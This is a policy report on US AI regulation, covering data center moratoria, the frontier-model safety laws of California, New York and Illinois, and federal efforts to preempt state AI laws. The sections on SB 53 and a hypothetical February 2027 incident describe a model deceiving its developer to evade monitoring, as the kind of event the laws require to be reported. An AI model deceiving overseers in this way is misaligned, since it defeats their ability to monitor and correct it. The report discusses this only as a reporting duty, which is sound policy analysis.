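New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on June 4, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, as Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* reports. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a narrower pause by executive order. The order stops certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, but exempts those used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. It does not cover local permits, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for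 Up to One Year*, so a town can still approve or refuse a project.

Hochul expects the pause to last about a year, but Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order has no fixed deadline. It ends when the state finishes an environmental study. As of May, data centers seeking a grid connection in New York had requested nearly 12 gigawatts, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Hughes reported in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (2026) that the legislature's bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision in early September.

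Hill County passed Texas's first local moratorium in May, according to posts by the research firm SemiAnalysis that PulseAugur collected, and by October the state's environmental agency had imposed its own pause.

Local moratoria could lead to statewide ones, but most states have not followed. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that governors and legislators were hesitant even though most states had at least one local pause. Some cities acted because their states had not. Boise's mayor, Lauren McLean, said that "in the absence of a statewide moratorium, I'm pulling the emergency brake." *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that local governments in the state passed or proposed at least 26 restrictions between June and October, after state rules were slow to arrive. These local pauses could still reduce pressure for state action if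 they satisfy the residents who would otherwise lobby the state.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes safeguards on AI, including protections for workers and the environment. The bill would use construction as leverage to get rules on AI itself, which a city can't do through zoning. Congress has not passed it. Industry critics of moratoriums prefer standards for new projects. For example, *A Data Center Moratorium Is a Moratorium on America's Future*, by Exowatt, which sells energy systems to data centers, proposes grid investment and benchmarks for efficiency and water use.

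### Efforts to override local refusals

West Virginia, by contrast, has gone furthest in limiting local control of data centers. A 2025 law bars its counties and cities from applying their zoning, noise or lighting rules to data centers that the state certifies as "high impact."

Other states could also block local data center moratoriums, but this would be harder politically than blocking local gas restrictions was. Republican legislatures that barred gas restrictions were mostly reacting to bans in Democratic cities, many of them in other states. The moratoriums are concentrated in the Midwest and South, according to Chang, so many Republican legislators would have to overrule their own voters.

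The federal government has tried to speed up its own permits. In July 2025, an executive order directed agencies to shorten environmental reviews for AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts and to offer federal land for them. Building on federal land may help some companies avoid local zoning, but faster federal permits don't help a company that can't get a required local permit.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws mostly leaves data center rules to the states. Section 8 calls for a federal law that would preempt many state AI laws but exempt state rules on data center infrastructure, except where they conflict with "generally applicable permitting reforms." Congress could therefore limit state and local permit rules through a general permitting law. Section 8 governs only the administration's recommendation, and Congress can write a broader or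 narrower bill.

### Less construction, or construction somewhere else?

Local moratoriums seem to have delayed little construction so far. SemiAnalysis checked individual projects and found about 21 gigawatts of planned data centers in areas with moratoriums, excluding the Texas state pause. It expected delays to only three projects totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, or 11% of the planned capacity in those areas, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. For comparison, SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027.

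The audit found that most moratoriums miss "the site, the permit, or the timeline." Savannah's moratorium shows how each can happen. It doesn't apply to OpenAI's campus, which is outside the city. It exempts a project if the developer has a permit and has already spent substantial money. A developer who doesn't plan to apply until the summer of 2027 may lose no time.

But an audit of planned projects can't count projects that developers never propose because they expect a refusal. It may also miss the effects of permanent rules that cities write during a pause. SemiAnalysis itself warned that laws, unlike moratoriums, don't expire, and Aton reported that varying local rules were already adding time and expense.

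The evidence that blocked projects move elsewhere is weaker. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* argues that the $785 billion large technology companies plan to spend "doesn't disappear, it relocates." Iceotope sells data center cooling equipment, and a spending total can't show where a rejected project went. No published study seems to track whether companies built rejected projects elsewhere.

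Such a study would also have to separate local opposition from other causes of delay. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, June 2026) disputes a popular claim about delays and cancellations and traces it to an article on shortages of electrical parts. A delayed project may be waiting for a transformer rather than a zoning vote.

Companies will probably build elsewhere while many places still accept data centers. If they need 20 sites and have 100 suitable ones, they could lose 50 and still build everything they planned, though perhaps with longer power lines or higher costs, but if they lost 90 they could build only half. The national total would fall only if refusals covered most of the places with enough land and power, or if states joined in, as New York has. Even then, frontier AI might not slow down first, because the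 largest AI companies can outbid universities and smaller firms for the remaining sites.

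## State laws on frontier AI models

Local governments can delay the data centers where companies train frontier models, but states have passed the laws on the models themselves. California passed the first in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in 2026. The three laws share much of their wording, and all derive from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

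### SB 1047's duties

According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was the first bill in any state or in Congress to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power, and some expensively modified versions of them.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to:

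- write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown," all before training began
- test whether the model could cause critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent it
- keep the model out of use, except for training and testing, if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours

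A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and every copy the developer controlled. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that this rule provoked a debate about *open models*, which anyone can download and change. The final text did not require developers to be able to switch off copies on other people's computers. But the duty of reasonable care covered versions modified by others, so the developer of an open model would still have had to plan for what strangers might do with it.

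Companies that rent out computing power would also have had to identify customers who bought enough of it to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' machines. Critics worried about surveillance and about companies having to share business information with competitors.

The attorney general could have sued for damages, including punitive damages, and for a penalty tied to the cost of training. If the computing power for a model cost $200 million, the penalty for a first violation that injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety could have been up to 10% of that, or $20 million. The limit for a later violation was 30%, or $60 million. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared the developer's precautions with those of companies that had built similarly powerful models.

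### Newsom's veto

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk.

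In the message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and said a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act. But he wrote that any such law had to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which concentrates even more on the largest developers. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. His objection about size therefore does not explain why he signed the second bill. The main change was in what those developers have to do, so the burden on them probably mattered more to Newsom than the threshold. However, SB 53 also had the support of an expert report, which he had in effect asked for in his veto message.

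### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. It recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow these recommendations, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto. The same piece calls SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The law's full text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025).

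| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Must set out protections that amount to reasonable care | Must describe the company's own approach to catastrophic risk |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Not prohibited; large developers publish a summary of their risk assessment |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
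| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Companies that rent out computing power | Must identify large customers | No duties |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious risks |

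An earlier version of SB 53 required audits starting in 2030 and had penalties of up to $10 million and a revenue threshold of $100 million. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) says legislators removed or weakened these terms to meet opponents' concerns. Anthropic, labor groups and AI safety groups supported the bill. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted more changes.

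Legislators also narrowed the definition of an incident. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Under SB 53, such a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. The main kind of incident that counts even if no one is hurt is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase *catastrophic risk*, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

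The one new duty requires large developers to send the state, about every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including unreleased ones.

### New York replaces its own law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, that version would have barred a developer from deploying a model in the state if doing so created an unreasonable risk of an incident involving more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to negotiate changes.

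New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December, and a follow-up bill then replaced its text with a version based on California's SB 53. The amended act has the same definitions as SB 53 and nearly the same list of topics for a safety framework. In matching introductory findings, both laws say that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily "as an industry best practice," but that not all developers disclose enough.

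The final law does not include the earlier ban on risky releases. Early versions of the act also included whistleblower protections and audits that were later dropped, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Some of New York's rules are stricter than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California requires them to describe only how they approach it. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, including additional reporting requirements. Large developers must tell this office who owns them and pay its costs.

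### Illinois brings back audits

Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four Senate amendments to Illinois's SB 315 on May 11, 2026. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House 110 to 0 on May 27 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, making Illinois the third state with a law on frontier AI models (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

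Republicans in both chambers cosponsored the Illinois bill, although President Trump had warned states against regulating AI. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes the bill as modeled on the California and New York laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) quotes an interview in which Edly-Allen dismissed the president's threats, saying of Illinois that "we're pretty independent."

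The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* was an independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. Large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety, may have no financial interest in the developer, and can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

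Much of this language comes from SB 1047. Both texts require the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel," and both require the lead auditor's signature. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois also follows SB 1047, as does the rule that the 72 hours begin when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Parts of the bill that Newsom vetoed have therefore become law in other states.

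Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency raised concerns about the Illinois bill. Legislators responded by clarifying auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of confidential information, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a report by the local radio station Rewind 93.5. They also postponed some of the requirements from 2027 to 2028.

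### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Required for large developers | Required for large developers, "in detail" | Required for large developers from 2028 |
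| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Rulemaking power | Narrow: the state may accept equivalent federal rules on incident reports | Broad: a state office may add reporting duties | Narrow: the state designates equivalent federal rules, which must include audits |
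| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |

Only the state attorneys general can seek the penalties in the table, which apply only to large developers, meaning those above the revenue threshold. A developer with $400 million in revenue must still report incidents and publish basic information about each new model, but the laws set no such penalty for failing to do so.

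### One incident in February 2027

Suppose a developer earned $600 million in 2026 and offers a frontier model in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, its engineers find logs that give them good reason to believe the model has been deceiving them to avoid monitoring. The deception occurred outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The engineers confirm their suspicion on Friday, February 5, and nobody has been hurt.

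| State | Who gets the report | When it is due |
|---|---|---|
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Thursday, February 4, at 9 a.m. |
| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | Thursday, February 4, at 9 a.m. |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services | February 16 or 20 |

If a company reasonably believes on Monday that an incident has occurred but is not certain until Friday, its reports to New York and Illinois would be due on Thursday, because a reasonable belief is enough to start the deadline in those states. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the law does not say whether that would be Monday or Friday.

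If there were an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company would have to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Otherwise, it would be simplest for the company to report to all three states by Thursday, and California's longer deadline would then make little difference.

Failing to report to any of the three states could cost the company up to $3 million for first violations, or 0.5% of its annual revenue. By February the company would also need a published safety framework for California and New York, and current ownership filings in New York and Illinois. It would not need a framework under Illinois law until 2028, the year of its first audit.

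### Why the laws match

The governors strongly influenced what the laws leave out. The legislatures in California and New York both passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed the California bill, and Hochul's negotiations removed the ban from New York's. The version that became law in each state relied mainly on disclosure.

Shared drafting better explains why the wording is so similar. CSIS found that state lawmakers coordinated with one another and that many of the same advocacy groups and AI companies took part in each debate. For example, Secure AI Project cosponsored SB 53 and later helped shape the Illinois amendments. Kim's text comparison showed that such close matching is unusual among state AI bills.

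Companies also wanted common rules. In 2025 Anthropic published a proposal that it said could work as state, federal or international law. It would have applied only to the largest developers and focused on disclosing their safety practices. Matching state laws save these companies money because they can write one safety framework that satisfies all three. The laws also require a report on each new model, but a developer can meet this requirement with its *system card*, a document on a model's abilities and risks that leading companies already published.

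The spread of state frontier AI laws resembles that of breach notification laws, where other states required what large companies were already doing for Californians. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with bills in other states quickly coming to resemble it once California had settled on a version that drew less opposition. Industry opposition helped limit what that version covered. CSIS notes that none of the newer state bills it studied revived the shutdown rule, one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions.

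### Spread or a weaker copy?

California's SB 53 is a weaker version of SB 1047, but its main duties have spread to other states. New York adopted them intact, although its final law is weaker than the act its legislature first passed. Illinois adopted them and added an audit requirement. Maryland and other states similarly strengthened the privacy law they had copied from Virginia.

Illinois restored only part of SB 1047's audit requirement. Auditors there will check whether a company has published the required documents and followed its own framework, whereas SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with a law that required reasonable care and banned unreasonably risky releases.

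The states had little chance to learn from one another's results. New York agreed to follow California's SB 53 before it had taken effect, and Illinois voted less than five months after it took effect. As with the first facial recognition bans, a shared campaign is a better explanation for the laws' spread than evidence that the rule worked.

Cities cannot easily add to these laws. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois went further by allowing only the state to regulate frontier models. Texas had already overridden local AI rules, so three large states have now ruled out the kind of local experiments that preceded many smoking laws.

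### Bills that stalled or shrank

Michigan's House Bill 4668, which the Republican state representative Sarah Lightner introduced in June 2025, would also require yearly audits. It would cover developers based on their spending instead of the computation they use. A developer would be covered if it spent at least $100 million on training its models over a year and at least $5 million on a single one. CSIS thinks the $5 million threshold was meant to catch models like China's DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost about $6 million. This would partly address Newsom's concern about small but dangerous models. In mid-2026, CSIS described the bill as far from final approval.

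A Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, is closer to SB 53. It uses the same thresholds and leaves audits optional, but it had not passed by mid-2026 either.

An earlier version of Virginia's SB 384 would have had the state license private organizations to verify AI safety. Legislators removed the licensing system, and the version they passed in 2026 only orders a study of the idea, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

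Illinois also had competing bills. House Bill 4799, listed by the Illinois General Assembly as the *AI Safety Measures Act* (2026), copied SB 53 closely and proposed a public computing center called ILCompute, named after California's planned CalCompute. Its last listed action was referral to the House Rules Committee in February 2026. Representative Daniel Didech proposed another bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined audits of frontier developers with child safety rules for chatbots. He then became the chief House sponsor of SB 315, which dealt only with frontier models. Counting each stalled bill as a failure would therefore understate support in Illinois for regulating frontier models.

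### How thin can a safety framework be?

SB 53 requires large developers to cover ten topics in their frameworks, including how they test for dangerous capabilities and protect their models from theft. But according to the Assembly committee's analysis, the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what they write. For example, a company could probably meet the requirement on outside evaluators by writing that it hires them when its own staff consider it useful. If a promise becomes inconvenient, the company can change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

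The law requires companies to follow their frameworks and forbids them to make misleading statements about doing so. This gives ambitious promises legal force, so a company takes less legal risk by making a vague one. For example, a company that promises to test every model for its ability to help build biological weapons could be fined for skipping a test, but a violation would be much harder to prove if the company had promised to test "where appropriate".

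Outside ratings suggest that many AI companies had weak safety practices to begin with. CSIS cites a review by the ratings group SaferAI that found "weak to very weak" risk management at every company it assessed, with a top score of 34%. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. The institute's review came before SB 53 took effect, and neither rating measures compliance with the law. A company could score badly on both and still comply, because SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety.

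Outsiders also have a hard time seeing how well the law is working. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. The state's first anonymized report on incidents is due on January 1, 2027, followed by New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

Outsiders cannot be sure which companies the laws cover. In May 2026, public estimates by the research group Epoch AI showed only three models above 10^26 operations, all from xAI or OpenAI, according to CSIS. The true number was almost certainly higher, because developers often do not disclose how much computation they use. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that file ownership statements. These lists, which New York City's hiring law lacks, will show which companies accept that the law applies to them.

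The Illinois audits should provide better evidence from 2028, especially about companies that break their own promises. They will do less about weak promises, because a company could pass by following a weak framework. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a bipartisan federal draft released in June 2026 would also have auditors judge whether a company's precautions are adequate.

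## The 2025 moratorium attempts and the executive order against state AI laws

The governors of California, New York and Illinois all signed their frontier laws after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters of the moratorium tried twice in 2025 to attach it to a bill that Congress was almost certain to pass. After both attempts failed, President Trump told federal agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws.

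### Ten years without state rules

In May 2025, House Republicans put the moratorium into their main budget bill. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included software whose scores or recommendations materially influence human decisions, so the moratorium would have covered hiring and rent-setting software as well as chatbots.

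States could still have enforced three kinds of law:

- laws that make AI easier to deploy, for example by speeding up permits
- general laws that treat AI like any other technology, such as a ban on discrimination in hiring
- laws that carry criminal penalties

New York City's bias audit requirement would not have qualified because it applies only to automated tools. The frontier laws would not have qualified either, because they single out AI developers and rely on civil penalties. The House text set no federal standard to replace any of these rules.

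The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, so one member switching from yes to no would have defeated it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it but said in June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

### The Senate's budget rule

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Supporters of the moratorium chose a budget bill because it can pass with a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. But the Byrd rule lets any senator object to a provision in such a bill that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy. The Senate's parliamentarian advises on which provisions break the rule, and keeping a provision that breaks it takes 60 votes.

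Because a ban on enforcing state laws has little to do with the federal budget, the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, tied the moratorium in early June to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states money to extend internet service. States that wanted the funding would have to comply with the moratorium. *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of the AI newsletter Transformer, quoted the law professor Gabriel Weil, who called the new spending a "fig leaf" and expected the parliamentarian to reject the provision anyway. Senator Edward Markey noticed that the revised bill still contained the original moratorium.

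Weil's prediction was wrong, but the parliamentarian's review did narrow the provision. By late June the condition applied only to states that took a share of $500 million in new money, and no longer threatened the program's existing $42 billion. This made the moratorium much weaker, because an equal share of the new money would have been $10 million per state, compared with about $850 million from the existing program. California could easily have given up $10 million to keep its AI laws.

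### How the vote reached 99 to 1

Opponents included Elizabeth Warren on the left and Josh Hawley on the right. Transformer reported that 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans, signed a letter asking Congress to remove the provision. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. Some mainly wanted to defend the states' authority, while others worried about children's safety or distrusted large technology companies. The industry was divided too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, criticized the moratorium in The New York Times.

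Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemption did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so a company could have challenged even a child safety law. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and proposed removing the moratorium. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

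The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium exaggerates the opposition to it, since Cruz himself voted for removal once it was certain to lose. Republicans held 53 seats, so with every Democrat opposed, four Republican defections were enough to defeat it. The moratorium lacked a majority, but the vote doesn't show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

### The defense bill

Three weeks later, in its AI Action Plan, the administration threatened states that had restrictive AI laws with a loss of federal money and possible preemption by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), according to Bloomberg Government's *State Efforts to Regulate AI Hiring Pivot After Trump Pushback*. House Republican leaders also looked for another bill to carry preemption. In November they considered the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Trump publicly supported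 the idea and called for one federal standard, but House leaders never released text for one.

The defense bill avoided the Byrd rule but needed 60 votes in the Senate, so at least seven Democrats would have had to support it. Some Republicans again opposed preemption, as did 36 state attorneys general. On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said preemption would not be in the bill and that supporters would look for another opportunity. Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025) presented the order as a response to these failed attempts.

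### The order's instruments

The order says that until Congress sets a national standard, the administration must "check the most onerous and excessive laws" coming from the states. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives work to the Justice and Commerce Departments, the FCC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two White House advisers:

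| Instrument | Deadline | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9; the department has since joined one xAI lawsuit and supported another |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline; still unpublished in late April |
| Conditions on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | States still waiting for guidance in late September |
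| FCC proceeding on a federal reporting standard that preempts state laws | 90 days after the list | Not due until the list appears |
| FTC statement on state laws that alter AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Draft published in July |
| Recommendation to Congress for a preemptive law | None | Published on March 20 |

The Commerce Department's list mattered most because several other steps depended on it. In April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department and the FTC had missed all three March deadlines. The department does not appear to have published a list since.

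### Two lawsuits that xAI started

The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the attorney general, made challenging state AI laws the task force's "sole responsibility." The memo covered laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are preempted by existing federal regulations, or are "otherwise unlawful." According to the law firm Baker Botts (2026), the task force had sued no one by March, partly because it was waiting for the Commerce Department's list.

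When the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April, it used neither of the grounds the order had named. In August it backed xAI again, against Minnesota's ban on AI software that makes fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view without making the government a party. ABC News reported in June that the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. Minnesota could fairly describe its ban as that kind of law.

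In March, Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) described the frontier laws in California and New York as the most likely first targets. Neither of the two cases concerns a frontier law, and xAI started both.

In November 2026 the Justice Department formed a separate task force on AI to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the department's main link to the White House's "Super Intelligence Force."

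### Broadband money remains uncertain

The order's main financial threat concerned BEAD's *non-deployment funds*, the money left over after states have paid for new networks. States with laws on the Commerce Department's list would lose access to these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." About $21 billion was at stake, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

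The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, postponed its guidance in March. Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told senators in February that states would keep the money, but that it was still unclear how the department would apply the condition on AI laws. In early September, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that state officials had mixed feelings about a new policy notice. At the end of that month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of their money, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

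The delay affected states with and without AI laws, so it did little to reward states that had refrained from passing them. It also put pressure on the administration, because rural Republican-led states wanted the money too.

The order also told agencies to consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. An agency could ask a state with a disputed AI law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. As of June, ABC News had found no indication that the administration had withheld money from any state over its AI laws.

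### The FTC's theory of deception

The July 2026 proposal that named Colorado's law came from the FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In its request for comments, the FTC (2026) said that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. The argument, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains it, has four steps:

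1. AI companies lead users to expect that a system will pursue the users' own goals as accurately as the technology allows.
2. A company that secretly steers the system toward another goal, such as an ideological one, deceives those users and breaks Section 5.
3. Wanting to comply with a state law does not excuse the deception.
4. If a state law requires that deception, federal law preempts it.

Under the proposal, a chatbot that invents a fact because of technical limits does not violate Section 5, but its developer might if they mislead people about how often this happens.

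According to Arnold & Porter, the proposal criticizes Colorado's replacement law as well as the original, because an AI company could still be liable when a customer uses its product to discriminate. The FTC believes a developer might try to avoid that risk by changing its product's outputs without telling users.

The theory's main weakness is that a company can usually obey both laws by disclosing what it has done. Suppose a developer changes a résumé-screening tool so that gaps in employment no longer lower a score, because that penalty was excluding many women. If the developer clearly tells the employers who buy the tool about the change, it has deceived nobody. The FTC accepts that disclosure can prevent a violation, although it warns that a notice buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

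The FTC could respond that the state law is an obstacle to federal policy because it makes undisclosed changes more likely. This argument is harder to win because the FTC Act prohibits deception but does not entitle companies to a single national rule. A policy statement also explains how an agency reads the law but does not create new law. Noah Kenney, a consultant quoted by Sequeira, called the likely effect "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption."

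The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the FTC that the proposal exceeded the agency's authority and would violate the First Amendment by making officials judge which AI answers are accurate enough (EFF, 2026). The comment period ended on July 31, and the FTC had apparently not issued a final version by December.

Even if courts accepted the theory, it would barely affect the frontier laws, which require developers to describe their safety practices, not to change a model's answers to make them fairer. A developer that trains its model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons could disclose this in the safety framework it must publish.

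### What an order can do to state law

The Supremacy Clause covers federal statutes and treaties, but not a president's policy. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with an international court's ruling on Mexican prisoners. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas could refuse, because no statute or treaty gave the president the power to override its law. An executive order against state AI laws has the same limitation. EPI, a think tank that opposes state preemption of local labor laws, noted that the order does not itself stop states from passing or enforcing laws. The order also asks Congress for a preemptive law, which suggests that it cannot override state laws on its own.

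An agency can preempt state law through its regulations, but only where Congress has given it authority. The closest precedent is *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The FCC had repealed its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, by reclassifying broadband as a service over which it had much less power. It also barred states from passing their own net neutrality rules. The court upheld most of the repeal but struck down the general bar on state rules. The court wrote that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law." California's net neutrality law later survived a challenge in the Ninth Circuit.

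The FCC is in a weaker position to preempt state laws on AI than on broadband, which it had regulated before. Public Knowledge, a group that supports net neutrality, argues in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* that the agency has never claimed authority over AI and that nothing in its governing statute appears relevant. The agency might instead argue that state AI laws obstruct telecommunications networks, which federal law protects. Attorneys general from 23 jurisdictions answered that their laws, on subjects such as rent setting and consumer scams, are not "remotely related" to such obstruction, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, promised to open a proceeding but said little about the result he wanted beyond calling the agency "open-minded," according to FedScoop.

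Grant conditions face a similar limit. Congress may attach conditions to federal money, as it did with tobacco sales, but an agency generally cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorize. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Trump's attempt to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, because Congress had not approved the condition. The 2021 law that created BEAD does not mention state AI laws. A state denied BEAD money over its AI laws could therefore challenge the denial without relying on the anti-commandeering doctrine, which would matter if the federal government ordered states to repeal their laws.

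### Pork and interstate commerce

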